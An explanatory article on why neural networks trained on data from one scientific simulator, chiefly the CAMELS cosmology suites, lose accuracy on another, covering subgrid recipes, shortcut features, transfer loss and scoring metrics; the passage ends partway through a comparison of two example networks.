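# When a neural network trained on one simulator fails on another

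## What a simulator's recipe is, and what changes when it is replaced

Researchers in many sciences train neural networks on simulated data. A network that predicts accurately on new data from its own simulator may fail badly on data from another simulator of the same system. *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite* (Nagamine, Oku and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a network trained on one family of simulated universes was applied unchanged to a second family, its typical error in predicting the density of matter rose from 0.035 to 0.132.

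Both families contain the same kinds of matter and obey the same law of gravity. They differ in the approximations each research group has written for the physics that no computer can yet calculate directly.

### Why a simulator needs a recipe

A simulator is a program that produces artificial data from a random seed and from parameter values that its user chooses. In cosmology, the program starts with a young, almost uniform universe, in which the seed determines where matter is slightly denser than average. It then calculates, in small time steps, how gravity and gas pressure move the matter until the present day. The equations for gravity and gas flow are not in dispute, but the simulated pieces of gas are far too large to represent individual stars. *The CAMELS project* (Villaescusa-Navarro, Anglés-Alcázar and colleagues, 2020) uses a cube about 120 million light-years across, containing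 some 17 million gas elements that each start with the mass of about 19 million suns. A star that explodes at the end of its life has the mass of perhaps twenty suns, about a millionth of the mass of one gas element.

Leaving the explosions out does not work either. *Hydrodynamical simulations of the galaxy population* (Crain and van de Voort, 2023) describes how, for many years, simulated galaxies formed far too many stars and ended up too heavy and too compact. They became much more realistic when modellers added feedback, the energy that exploding stars and black holes return to the surrounding gas, which keeps the gas from cooling and collapsing into stars. The program cannot calculate how much of this energy reaches the scales it follows, so modellers have to write a rule for it. Together, such rules and approximations are the simulator's recipe. Astronomers call it a subgrid model because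 it covers processes too small for the simulation's finest grid.

A recipe contains free numbers that theory does not supply. *The EAGLE project* (2014), which introduced one of the best-known galaxy simulations, argues that simulations of this size cannot predict the efficiency of feedback from first principles. Modellers therefore tune the numbers until the simulated galaxies match chosen observations, most often the count of galaxies at each mass. More than one recipe can produce such a match. In *The EAGLE simulations of galaxy formation* (2015), several versions of the same model reproduced the observed count but made unrealistically compact galaxies. Crain and van de Voort found that leading simulators with dissimilar rules for feedback can also produce similar populations of galaxies, yet disagree markedly about how much gas flows into and out of them. Modellers can defend any of these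 recipes by citing the observations it matches, but nobody can yet show which is closest to the truth.

Recipes can disagree widely on what they were not tuned to match. Nagamine and colleagues compared their CROCODILE simulations with IllustrisTNG, whose recipe produced their network's training data. In halos (the clumps of dark matter in which galaxies sit) up to roughly the mass of the Milky Way's, the two agree to within 10% on the share of the available gas that turns into stars. In the heaviest halos, CROCODILE turns 2.5 times as much gas into stars. Feedback also smooths out matter on small scales. In IllustrisTNG it lowers the power spectrum, a measure of how strongly matter clumps at each length, by up to about 27%, but in CROCODILE by only a few per cent. This difference matters because clumping is one of the things cosmologists hope to use to infer the basic parameters of the universe.

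### The simulators

Most of the evidence comes from CAMELS (Cosmology and Astrophysics with MachinE Learning Simulations), a public collection of many small simulated universes. In June 2026 it contained 16,960 simulations, 9,752 of which follow gas and stars as well as gravity. The project sorts them into suites, each run with one code and one recipe but with varying parameters and random seeds. The first suites were IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. *The CAMELS project* (Ni, Genel and colleagues, 2023) added Astrid to test whether a network that worked on two recipes would also work on a third. These three suites tie their galactic winds to properties of the whole galaxy or halo. CROCODILE, a later addition, sets the strength of stellar feedback from detailed simulations of the hot bubbles that supernovae blow, and makes it depend on the nearby gas.

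| Suite | Code | What black holes do to the gas around them | Simulations with gas, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | Arepo | Heat it when feeding fast; kick it in random directions when feeding slowly | 4,411 |
| SIMBA | Gizmo | Drive two-sided winds and jets, with some X-ray heating | 1,171 |
| Astrid | MP-Gadget | Heat it when feeding fast; kick it only if very heavy, and more mildly than in IllustrisTNG | 2,080 |
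| Magneticum | OpenGadget | Act on it through a modified version of a model from 2005 | 77 |
| SWIFT-EAGLE | Swift | Heat it | 1,052 |
| CROCODILE | Gadget4-Osaka | Heat it, with settings that differ from EAGLE's | 408 |

SWIFT-EAGLE and SIMBA make the plainest contrast. According to CAMELS's *Codes*, a guide to the programs, black holes in SWIFT-EAGLE return energy in one form only, as heat. The EAGLE rule picks nearby gas elements at random and raises each to a preset temperature, with the odds set so that the average energy comes out right. In SIMBA the black hole mostly pushes. Gas leaves in two opposite directions, and if the black hole outweighs about 30 million suns and is feeding slowly, the program adds a jet speed of

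v_jet = 7,000 km/s × min[1, log₁₀(0.2/λ)],

where λ is the feeding rate as a fraction of the Eddington rate, the limit at which the black hole's own radiation would hold back the infalling gas. At λ = 0.2 the formula adds nothing. At 0.1 it adds about 2,100 km/s, and at 0.02 or below the full 7,000. Observations motivate these numbers, but nobody has derived them.

Every suite in the table has a parameter called A_AGN2, where AGN stands for active galactic nucleus, a feeding black hole. The parameter controls something different in each suite, so doubling it in two suites changes different physics. In IllustrisTNG it controls how rare and how violent the kicks are, in SIMBA the speed of the jets, in Astrid the efficiency of heating, and in CROCODILE the temperature jump of the heated gas.

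The early-universe example is the Epoch of Reionization, when radiation from the first galaxies ionised the hydrogen between them, stripping it of its electrons. *Mitigating Simulator Dependence in AI Parameter Inference for the Epoch of Reionization* (Solt, Pober and Bach, 2026) uses two fast programs to simulate it. 21cmFAST draws spheres of shrinking radius around each point and counts the point as ionised once ζ·f_coll ≥ 1, where f_coll is the fraction of matter in the sphere that has collapsed into sufficiently heavy halos and ζ is the efficiency with which that matter produces ionising light. zreion assumes that, on large scales, a region's density determines when it ionises, through a formula with three free parameters, and does not model the light. 21cmFAST itself can follow either of two recipes when a sphere passes the test. It can ionise only the central point or the sphere's whole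 volume, and the second option gives larger, rounder bubbles. Studies conflict on which is more realistic.

Pythia and Herwig simulate proton collisions, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider. The quarks and gluons that fly out of a collision radiate further quarks and gluons in a cascade called the parton shower. The products then bind into the particles that a detector records. Physicists can calculate the cascade only approximately, and they rely on models fitted to data for the binding. *Parton Shower Uncertainties in Jet Substructure Analyses with Deep Neural Networks* (Barnard, Dawe and colleagues, 2016) describes how the standard showers differ. Pythia orders successive emissions by their momentum perpendicular to the direction of flight, while Herwig orders them by angle. Both adequately described the collider's data at the time.

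In robotics, the simulators are physics engines, which calculate how a robot's limbs move under the forces of its motors. NVIDIA built Isaac Gym to run thousands of simulated robots at once on a graphics processor, and Google DeepMind maintains MuJoCo, an open-source engine. Both programs use Newton's laws to calculate how a leg swings freely. When the foot meets the floor, the outcome depends on tiny deformations that neither program resolves, so each uses its own recipe to calculate the contact forces. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft and finds the forces by solving an optimisation problem at each time step. Isaac Gym uses NVIDIA's PhysX engine, which goes through the contacts repeatedly, correcting the forces until the errors are small. A network trained in these simulators outputs motor commands, and there is no single right answer to compare them with, so engineers judge the network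 by whether the robot walks.

### Labels, test sets and posteriors

In the other fields, the network trains on many examples, each pairing simulated data (a map of gas, say, or a catalogue of galaxies) with a label, the correct value of the quantity the network should predict. An algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the predictions come close to the labels. Simulations are attractive for this because they give the label exactly. The label is often a value that somebody typed in before the run, but it doesn't have to be an input. The simulator zreion has no parameter ζ, so Solt and colleagues instead chose the duration of reionization as their label. This is the interval between the moments when 25% and 75% of the hydrogen had become ionised, and any simulator of the period yields it.

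Two cosmological labels recur. The matter density, Ω_m, is the present density of all matter, dark and ordinary, divided by the critical density, which is the total density of a universe with flat geometry. A value of 0.3 means that matter supplies 30% of that total. The fluctuation amplitude, σ_8, measures how uneven the matter is. It is the typical fractional difference between the average matter density and the density inside a randomly placed sphere with a radius of about 40 million light-years (8 megaparsecs divided by h, the Hubble constant in units of 100 km/s per megaparsec). The calculation treats fluctuations as if they had kept growing in the simple way they do while small. CAMELS varies Ω_m between 0.1 and 0.5 and σ_8 between 0.6 and 1.0, so the error of 0.132 in CROCODILE is a third of the whole range of Ω_m.

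Researchers test a network on examples kept out of training. The test is in-distribution if these examples come from the simulator used in training. Data from a simulator not used in training are out-of-distribution, and Solt and colleagues use the term the same way. A low error on an in-distribution test set shows that the network has done more than memorise its training examples. Most papers report this error first.

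Many networks also state how uncertain they are. The full answer to the question "what is Ω_m, given these data?" is a posterior, the probability distribution over the parameter's value given the data. Bayes's rule gives it as

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) · p(θ),

with θ for the parameter and x for the data. The prior, p(θ), is the spread of values considered possible beforehand, which in practice means the spread of values in the training set. The other factor, p(x | θ), says how readily the simulator produces data like x when the parameter is θ. A network commonly reports two numbers that summarise the posterior, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. One way to train it is to penalise (θ − μ)², which on average is smallest when μ is the posterior mean, and to penalise also the gap between (θ − μ)² and σ², which pushes σ² towards the average squared error for inputs of that kind. An output of 0.30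 ± 0.04 then means that among simulated universes that look like this one, the true values scatter around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The comparison is with universes from the training simulator. Since p(x | θ) belongs to one particular simulator, so do the estimate and its error bar.

### New parameter values, a new recipe, and reality

Claims that a network is "robust" can refer to any of three changes in the data, and they are of very different difficulty.

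The mildest change is to the parameter values within one recipe. The CAMELS *General description* lists sets of simulations made for this purpose. Some vary every parameter and the seed together, some vary one parameter at a time, and some vary only the seed. *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (Genel, Jo and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, with 1,192 simulations that explore 35 parameters of the IllustrisTNG model, five of them cosmological. The training data in such a set include weak and strong winds and early and late ionising radiation, so a network must learn signs of Ω_m that persist across all of them. But every simulation in the set still follows the IllustrisTNG rules, and no setting of the 35 parameters will produce SIMBA's jets.

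Replacing the recipe changes the rules themselves, and Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues described training on one code and recipe and testing on another as the more stringent test. In CAMELS the code usually changes along with the recipe, so moving from IllustrisTNG to SIMBA changes the method for moving gas as well as the feedback. Obsidian is a rare exception because it keeps SIMBA's code, cooling, star formation and stellar feedback and replaces only the black-hole model, but CAMELS has just 27 Obsidian runs, all at fixed parameter values. Two recipes can also overlap in one measured quantity while differing widely in another. For example, as CROCODILE's parameters vary across their full range, the share of gas turned into stars goes from below the standard IllustrisTNG value to above it at every halo mass compared.

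Moving from simulations to real observations is a larger change than moving between simulators. Telescopes and detectors add noise and miss faint objects, no recipe matches nature exactly, and the true value of Ω_m is unknown, so a network's estimate can't be checked against it. Researchers therefore test on a simulator that they kept out of training. Solt and colleagues treat their held-out simulators as proxies for the real universe, and Ni and colleagues recommend testing on as many galaxy-formation models as possible before trusting a network with observations. Such tests are less informative when the recipes are similar. Nagamine and colleagues are wary of the older CAMELS suites for this reason. The codes differ a good deal, but their feedback rules share a structure, and modellers tuned them to much the same observations.

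## Why low error on one simulator does not carry over to another

A network can do well on the simulator it was trained on and fail on another even if nobody made a mistake, because training minimises error only on data from the first simulator.

### What training on one simulator produces

Call the training simulator A, the label t, the input x and the network's output f(x). Training makes the average of the squared error (t − f(x))² over examples from A as small as possible. For any network, this average is the sum of two terms:

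error on A = E_A[Var_A(t | x)] + E_A[(f(x) − m_A(x))²].

Here E_A is an average over A's examples, m_A(x) is the average label among those examples with input x, and Var_A(t | x) is the variance of their labels around that average. No network can reduce the first term, which is nonzero because universes with different labels can produce the same data. The second term is zero if f(x) equals m_A(x) everywhere. A flexible network with plenty of training data therefore approximates m_A, which is the mean of the posterior under simulator A and, like the posterior, depends on the simulator.

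Testing the network on new examples from A estimates the same two terms, and a larger test set only estimates them more precisely. The formula includes no other simulator. If part of m_A's shape comes from A's recipe, a network that reproduces that part gets a lower test error than one that doesn't. A network that relies on the effects of gravity also gets the same test error as one that relies on how A's black holes heat gas, as long as both patterns predict the label equally well in A.

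For a second simulator, B, the same formula holds with B's averages in place of A's. An ideal network trained on B would output m_B(x). The transfer loss is the extra error on B that comes from having trained on A instead, and for ideal networks it is

transfer loss = E_B[(m_A(x) − m_B(x))²].

So the loss depends on how far apart the two averages are at the inputs that B produces. Two kinds of difference between the simulators can raise it. In a range mismatch, B produces inputs that never occur in A, so m_A has no examples to average there and the network's output depends on how it extrapolates. In a changed relation, the same input occurs in both simulators but has different labels. More training data from A fixes neither problem, because A never produces the missing inputs, and where the relation has changed, better training only brings the network closer to the wrong average.

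Numerical artefacts are patterns that come from a simulator's computational settings, such as the size of its grid cells or the mass of its simulated particles, and not from the physics it represents. They can appear even when two simulators solve the same equations, and they can cause a range mismatch or a changed relation.

### A worked example with two inputs

Let the label t have mean 0 and variance 1. The network receives two inputs. In both simulators, the first is x1 = t + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1. The second is x2 = c·t + noise, where the noise has variance only 0.01 and the constant c is 1 in simulator A and 0.5 in simulator B. All the noise is independent and Gaussian.

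The best predictor for A weights each piece of information by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. The prior knowledge that t is somewhere around 0 has precision 1, x1 has precision 10 and x2 has precision 100, which makes 111 in total. The best estimate is therefore

f(x) = (10/111)·x1 + (100/111)·x2 = 0.090·x1 + 0.901·x2,

and its mean squared error on A is 1/111, or 0.009. A network that also states its uncertainty would learn to state a variance of 0.009.

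In B, x2 is on average half of t, so the same formula gives on average (0.090 + 0.901 × 0.5)·t = 0.541·t. The missing 0.459·t contributes 0.459² = 0.211 to the mean squared error, and the noise adds 0.009, for a total of 0.220. The stated variance is still 0.009, because in this example it is a constant fitted to A's examples. Chi-squared, the mean squared error in units of the stated variance, is about 24 on B, whereas a calibrated network would have about 1.

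| Predictor | Error on A | Error on B | Stated variance | Chi-squared on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A, using both inputs | 0.009 | 0.220 | 0.009 | 24 |
| Best using x1 alone | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 |
| Best for B, using both inputs | 0.471 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 1 |

The second input, x2, is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training simulator but not in others. Using it is optimal in training. A predictor that ignores it has ten times the error on A, so anyone who chooses between networks by their test error on A will choose the one that fails on B. x2 is still informative in B, where the best predictor gives it even more weight, 1.389, and has less than a third of the error of x1 alone. The predictor trained on A with both inputs fails on B only because c has changed too much. It would still beat the one that uses x1 alone for any value of c in B between about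 0.69 and 1.33.

The predictor's stated uncertainty does not protect against this error either. If t is 1 and the noise is zero, the predictor trained on A returns 0.54 ± 0.09 in B, nearly five standard deviations from the true value. Checking each input separately would not reveal the problem, because x2 varies less in B than in A and so stays within the range seen in training. Only the gap between x1 and x2 is unusual, and even that exceeds three of A's standard deviations in only about one in ten examples from B.

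*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. One of its examples is a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays and had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) points out that networks trained by the same procedure can score equally well on tests but behave differently in use, even if they differ only in the random numbers that started their training.

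A slightly different version of the example illustrates underspecification. Suppose that in A the second input were an exact copy of the first, noise included. Only the sum of the two weights would then affect the error on A, so a network that puts all its weight on x1 would have the same error as one that puts it all on x2. If B halves x2, the network that uses x1 is unaffected, while the one that uses x2 outputs about half the correct value. In this version, a network can reach low error on A without using the shortcut, but the training data does not favor that solution over one that uses it.

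Later tests between simulators showed that in simulated galaxies, the pattern that fails to carry over is often a real physical relation whose strength depends on how each simulator models the physics. That makes it harder to dismiss than the hospital's mark on an X-ray, which has nothing to do with pneumonia and is easy to reject once noticed.

### A changed relation in simulated galaxies

Liao, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Cosmology with one galaxy*, give an unusually clear view of such a relation, because they replaced the network with a formula. They used symbolic regression, a search in which a program combines and mutates candidate equations and keeps those that are accurate and short. Its result gives the matter density from the properties of one galaxy:

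Ω_m = ln[s(q/k) + c₀] − a₀/R, with s(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)).

The quantity q rises with the speeds of the matter in the galaxy and with the share of heavy elements in its stars, and falls with the total mass of its stars. R compares the size of the stellar part with that of the whole galaxy. Liao and colleagues found the form of the equation using IllustrisTNG galaxies and kept it for three other suites, refitting only the numbers k, c₀ and a₀. c₀ hardly changed, but k was 5.68 in IllustrisTNG, 4.71 in Astrid, 8.58 in SWIFT-EAGLE and 14.88 in SIMBA.

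For a galaxy with q = 14.8, leaving out the small last term, the formula gives Ω_m = 0.30 with SIMBA's numbers and 0.44 with IllustrisTNG's. The difference is about a third of the range CAMELS covers and well above the formula's typical error of 0.056 within IllustrisTNG. The formula fits SIMBA and SWIFT-EAGLE less well, so their values of k are less reliable, but the gap between 5.68 and 14.88 is large.

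Liao and colleagues present the result as evidence of robustness, since one equation works for four suites after what they consider a modest recalibration. This is reasonable as a claim about physics, because the same combination of properties carries information about Ω_m in all four. They interpret k as a measure of how strongly feedback keeps gas from taking part in star formation, which would explain why it changes with the recipe. For prediction, however, k has the same role as c in the worked example. Refitting it requires galaxies whose Ω_m is already known, and there are no such galaxies in the real universe.

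### Failures with a single galaxy

The formula came from a surprising result with neural networks. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022) trained networks to infer Ω_m from the properties of a single simulated galaxy, such as its gas mass, star formation rate and size. They used 17 properties per galaxy from IllustrisTNG and 14 from SIMBA. They trained the networks on all the galaxies in 850 simulations and tested them on 50 others with different parameter values and random seeds. The error, averaged over the galaxies in each test simulation, was 0.034 for IllustrisTNG and about 0.037 for SIMBA. A network that ignored its input and always output 0.30 would have an error of about 0.115 over the simulated range of Ω_m.

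This test was careful, but it stayed within one recipe and did not predict how the networks would perform on another. The researchers trained networks on the 14 properties that the two suites share and applied each network to the other suite. Neither could infer the right Ω_m in most of the test simulations. A method based on decision trees failed in the same way, so the problem was not specific to neural networks. The models still failed when Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues reduced the input to three quantities with an obvious physical meaning: the mass of the stars, their content of heavy elements, and the maximum circular speed, which is the highest speed of a circular orbit in the galaxy's gravity. The failure therefore did not depend on including some obscure property.

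The researchers left two explanations open. The models might have learned something particular to each simulator, or the two suites might not overlap in the space of galaxy properties. The researchers leaned towards the second, because plots of the three quantities showed IllustrisTNG and SIMBA galaxies distributed differently. Yet the trend with Ω_m was similar in both suites. At a given stellar mass, a higher Ω_m goes with a higher circular speed, probably because galaxies then contain more dark matter. Such plots cannot distinguish between the two explanations, since a changed relation would also shift where galaxies with a given Ω_m appear. Despite a large overall bias, the true value lay within the uncertainty stated by the network trained on IllustrisTNG for a large fraction of individual SIMBA galaxies.

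Echeverri, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2023) examined this unevenness more closely in *Cosmology with one galaxy?*. They trained separate networks on IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and Astrid and tested all three on those suites and on Magneticum, which had too few simulations to train on. None of the networks transferred reliably. They calculated chi-squared for each galaxy and counted the galaxy as an outlier if the value was 7 or more, meaning the prediction was wrong by at least 2.6 times the stated standard deviation. With calibrated, bell-shaped errors, about 0.8% of galaxies would be outliers. For the network trained on Astrid, outliers made up less than 1% of new Astrid galaxies, but 11% of galaxies in IllustrisTNG, 26% in SIMBA and 30% in Magneticum.

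Much of the error came from a minority of galaxies. After Echeverri and colleagues removed the outliers, the networks trained on IllustrisTNG and Astrid did well on every suite, except on Magneticum galaxies with Ω_m above about 0.3. To see how the outliers differed, they plotted four properties of the ten worst galaxies from each suite against those of Astrid's training galaxies. The worst cases from the other three suites showed a range mismatch: they lay far from most of the training data, often in just one or two of the properties.

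The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Ten galaxies per suite is a small sample, and galaxies picked at random from the other suites also often lay in the tails of Astrid's distribution. Echeverri and colleagues say that their analysis was not rigorous. They also needed the true Ω_m to identify the outliers, and removing the largest errors from any set of predictions improves the average. Removing the outliers did not fix the network trained on SIMBA, which still systematically overestimated low values of Ω_m on galaxies that were not outliers by its own stated uncertainties. This result is more telling, because extrapolation does not easily explain a steady bias on ordinary galaxies. The bias looks more like the effect of a changed relation. Both explanations that the 2022 study left open are probably right, but nobody has measured how much each contributes.

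### Opposite errors from galaxy catalogues

If the relation between input and label differs between two simulators, swapping the training and test simulators should reverse the direction of the error. In the worked example, the predictor trained on A gives 0.54·t on B, which is too small, while the predictor trained on B gives 1.67·t on A, which is too large. A range mismatch need not produce this symmetry, because extrapolation can err in either direction.

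Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro (2022) found this kind of reversal in *Learning cosmology and clustering with cosmic graphs*. Their networks estimated Ω_m from a whole catalogue of galaxies instead of a single galaxy. They turned each catalogue into a graph, with a point for each galaxy and a line between any two galaxies closer together than a chosen distance. The network passed information along the lines, then combined the results from all points into its estimate. It used only distances and angles between galaxies, so moving or rotating the whole catalogue did not change the estimate.

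Given only galaxy positions, the networks had an average error of 12 to 13% of the true value of Ω_m on new catalogues from the training suite. Their uncertainties were nearly right, with a chi-squared of about 1.2. On the other suite, the error rose to about 20%. Networks trained on IllustrisTNG overestimated Ω_m in SIMBA, and those trained on SIMBA underestimated it in IllustrisTNG.

One possible reason is that the simulators produce different numbers of galaxies. An average catalogue contained about 700 galaxies in IllustrisTNG and about 1,200 in SIMBA, and the network received the logarithm of this number as one of its inputs. Within a suite, simulations with a higher Ω_m tend to contain more galaxies. A network trained on IllustrisTNG might therefore overestimate Ω_m for SIMBA's larger catalogues, and one trained on SIMBA might underestimate it for IllustrisTNG's smaller ones. The observed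 errors are in these directions. Villanueva-Domingo and Villaescusa-Navarro suggested the different abundance of small galaxies as a possible cause but did not test it. However, the number of galaxies varies too much at a given Ω_m to explain the networks' accuracy within a suite, so they must also have used the arrangement of the galaxies. This arrangement may contribute to the failure too, because the best networks joined only galaxies within roughly half a million to two million light-years of one another, and feedback may strongly influence where small galaxies appear over such short distances.

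Adding galaxy properties to the inputs widened the gap between the error within a suite and the error on the other suite. With stellar mass, stellar radius and heavy-element content, the error within a suite fell to between 6 and 8%, but on the other suite it was again about 20%. Adding the maximum circular speed lowered the error within a suite to between 3.5 and 4.7%, but raised it further on the other suite. Circular speed was the most informative of the four properties, giving errors of around 5% when combined with only the positions. The input that helped most in training therefore also did the most harm on the other suite, as x2 does in the worked example. Plots of how the galaxy properties vary with Ω_m support this reading, since the trends differed visibly between the two suites.

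### When the equations are the same

All these comparisons changed the code along with the recipe, so they don't show how much of the failure came from the code. Simulations of gravity alone can separate the two because they include no feedback. In *Field-Level Comparison and Robustness Analysis of Cosmological N-Body Simulations*, Bayer, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues (2025) trained a network on maps of matter from 1,000 simulations made with Gadget, a widely used gravity code. They then tested it on maps from other codes that solve the same equations. The network did well on Abacus, CUBEP³M and PKDGrav3. On Ramses, its errors exceeded 20% for both Ω_m and σ_8, and it always overestimated Ω_m and underestimated σ_8. This bias was at least as bad as the one on IllustrisTNG maps, which include gas, stars and black holes.

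The usual statistical comparison would not have predicted this failure, because the power spectra of all the codes agreed to within a few per cent for the same initial conditions. A point-by-point comparison of the maps would have wrongly singled out CUBEP³M, which matched Gadget worst. CUBEP³M seems to form the same structures in slightly shifted places, and a network can estimate Ω_m without their exact positions. Two simulators can therefore differ conspicuously without any transfer loss, provided that the differences do not affect m_A.

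Bayer and colleagues traced the failure on Ramses to its grid. Ramses refines its grid only where enough matter has collected, so it leaves the nearly empty regions between galaxies smooth. Gadget uses the same fine force calculation everywhere and produces small clumps in those regions, some of which may not be physical. A network that uses every pixel can pick up information from these clumps. It might even infer Ω_m from the mass of the simulation's particles rather than from cosmology, because in a box of fixed size with a fixed number of particles, each particle has to be heavier if the universe contains more matter.

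Three experiments support the diagnosis. When Bayer and colleagues ran Gadget at twice the resolution, the network trained on ordinary Gadget maps was biased on the new maps, although the code had not changed. When they made Ramses refine its grid much more readily, which brings it closer to Gadget, the bias in Ω_m disappeared and the bias in σ_8 shrank and changed sign. When they blurred the training and test maps over about six pixels, they recovered both parameters correctly on Ramses and on high-resolution Gadget, though with wider uncertainties because the blurring removed real information along with the artefact.

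A network can remain accurate across gravity codes. An earlier network from *Robust field-level inference with dark matter halos* (2022) used catalogues of halos instead of maps and was about equally accurate on halos from several gravity codes. A halo is a large, dense object, and its position and mass depend less than a map's individual pixels on how a code treats nearly empty space.

The result from 2025 also casts some doubt on the galaxy studies, because the galaxy suites use different gravity solvers as well as different recipes. Bayer and colleagues suggest that the solvers may cause part of the failure between such suites. In 2022, Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues considered whether their single-galaxy networks might be exploiting the particle mass. They thought it unlikely, since none of the properties that mattered most to the predictions obviously reveals that mass, but they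 could not rule out some numerical artefact.

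## Setting up and scoring a test between simulators

A network's error on a second simulator depends on the two simulators' recipes, but differences in resolution, label range or training set size can also raise it. Some simulators are also harder than others for any network. A useful test excludes these influences or measures them separately.

### The procedure

Lovell, Starkenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Universe*, tested networks across four CAMELS suites and took most of the necessary precautions. Their networks estimated the parameters of a simulated universe from the light of its galaxies. The input was 132 numbers describing how many galaxies had each brightness in seven bands from the ultraviolet to the near infrared, and how four colours (differences in brightness between two bands) were distributed.

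The label a network predicts needs the same definition in every simulator. Otherwise, a high error reflects the different definitions rather than the network. Ω_m and σ_8 meet this condition, but the feedback parameters do not, even where two suites describe them in the same words. In both IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, a parameter called A_SN2 sets the speed of galactic winds, but Lovell and colleagues found that raising it makes galaxies brighter in the ultraviolet only in SIMBA. They therefore tested only Ω_m and σ_8 across suites.

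If the simulators share no suitable input parameter, a quantity measured from their output can serve as the label, as the duration of reionization does. *Identification of b jets using QCD-inspired observables* (Fedkevych, Khosa and colleagues, 2022) does this for jets, the narrow sprays of particles that fast quarks and gluons produce. It labels a jet as a b jet if a particle containing a bottom quark, with at least a set minimum momentum, lies close to the jet's axis. This rule works the same way on output from Pythia and Herwig.

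The labels should also have the same range and distribution in every simulator. The training labels act as the prior, so a network trained only on universes with Ω_m between 0.1 and 0.3 will rarely output 0.45. It would fail on a simulator with a wider range even if the two recipes were identical. The CAMELS suites that Lovell and colleagues used avoid this error by spreading Ω_m and σ_8 evenly over the same intervals.

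The simulations should also match in resolution, volume and how objects are selected. Bayer and colleagues biased their network's estimates by running the same gravity code at twice the resolution, so a mismatch in resolution can be mistaken for a difference between recipes. Lovell and colleagues used simulations with the same volume and the same number of gas and dark-matter elements. They kept every galaxy with a stellar mass above 100 million suns, and they calculated starlight and its dimming by dust with one model for all four suites. SIMBA predicts its own dust, but they ignored those predictions for consistency.

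A test should match the simulators on what researchers choose, such as the rule for selecting galaxies, but not on what each simulator's recipe produces. With the same selection and standard parameter values, a simulation contains about 880 galaxies in IllustrisTNG and about 1,610 in SWIFT-EAGLE. Discarding galaxies until the numbers agreed would remove part of the difference the test is supposed to measure.

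Each simulation has to go entirely into either the training set or the test set. All the galaxies in one simulation share the same value of Ω_m and grew from the same initial fluctuations. If some of them go into training and others into the test set, a flexible network can reach a low error by identifying the simulation and reproducing its label. Lovell and colleagues ruled this out by summarising each simulation in one input, and they set aside 10% of the 1,000 simulations in each suite for testing. A test set of 100 simulations contains only 100 independent labels, however many galaxies there are. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measured typical error is uncertain by about 7%.

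Random seeds need the same care across suites. If a simulation in suite A and one in suite B had the same parameters and started from the same fluctuations, the arrangement of matter in the second would resemble one that a network trained on the first had already seen. The test would then understate how much the change of recipe degrades the network's predictions. Lovell and colleagues also describe a subtler overlap. When they combined data from three epochs of one simulation, the input included the same galaxies at three different ages. This may make the estimates tighter than a real survey would allow, because a telescope sees each galaxy at only one age.

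The amount of training data and the network design should be the same for every simulator. If one network trains on 1,000 simulations from A and another on 70 from B, the second may do badly on B because it has seen too little data, making the network trained on A look good in comparison. Training also involves chance. Aguilar-Saavedra (2022), in *Taming modeling uncertainties with Mass Unspecific Supervised Tagging*, trained every network five times and plotted the spread to distinguish the effect of the training simulator from chance variation between runs.

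After training, the researchers freeze the weights and everything else they fitted to A. These fitted values usually include the mean and standard deviation of the training set, which rescale the network's inputs. Recalculating them on B would partly adapt the network to B, as would stopping training when the error on B is lowest. Both may be sensible remedies, but B would then no longer be an unseen simulator, and a fair test would need a third simulator.

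The last step is to train a network on each simulator and test each network on all of them, including the one it was trained on. With four simulators, this gives sixteen combinations. Many studies omit some of them, usually because training on only one simulator takes less computation. The jet-tagging results below show how much a study can miss as a result.

### What each score measures

Let θ_i be the true label of test example i, μ_i the network's estimate, σ_i its stated standard deviation and N the number of examples. The most common score is the root mean squared error:

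RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (θ_i − μ_i)²].

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) has the same units as the label, so an RMSE of 0.05 in Ω_m means a typical error of 0.05. It does not show how the errors are distributed. If 99 estimates are perfect and one is wrong by 0.3, the RMSE is 0.03, the same as if every estimate were wrong by 0.03.

The RMSE also ignores the direction of the errors, which the bias measures:

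bias = (1/N) Σ (μ_i − θ_i).

A positive bias means the estimates are too high on average, but errors of opposite sign cancel. For example, a network that always outputs 0.30 has no bias over labels spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, even though it overestimates all labels below 0.30 and underestimates all labels above it. A plot of the error against the true label shows this pattern, so it is worth making one as well as averaging the error.

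R-squared, also called the coefficient of determination, compares the squared errors with the spread of the labels:

R² = 1 − Σ (θ_i − μ_i)² / Σ (θ_i − θ̄)²,

where θ̄ is the average label in the test set. A perfect network has an R² of 1. Always answering θ̄ gives 0, and a network that does worse than that has a negative R², which happens easily on an unfamiliar simulator. The score depends on the range of the labels as much as on the network. An RMSE of 0.05 gives an R² of 0.81 if Ω_m is spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.5, but −2 if it is spread between 0.25 and 0.35. Comparing R² between simulators with different ranges is therefore misleading.

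None of these scores uses the stated uncertainties. Chi-squared does:

χ² = (1/N) Σ (θ_i − μ_i)² / σ_i².

A value above 1 means that the uncertainties are too small on average, and a value below 1 means that they are too large. A network can score 1 without being useful. For example, one that always outputs 0.30 ± 0.115 does so over the CAMELS range of Ω_m. Individual uncertainties can also be wrong when the value is 1, because some that are too small can offset others that are too large.

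A small invented example shows how far the scores can diverge. Networks P and Q estimate Ω_m for the same four universes:

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| True value 0.15 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |
| True value 0.25 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| True value 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.40 ± 0.01 |
| True value 0.45 | 0.50 ± 0.05 | 0.50 ± 0.01 |
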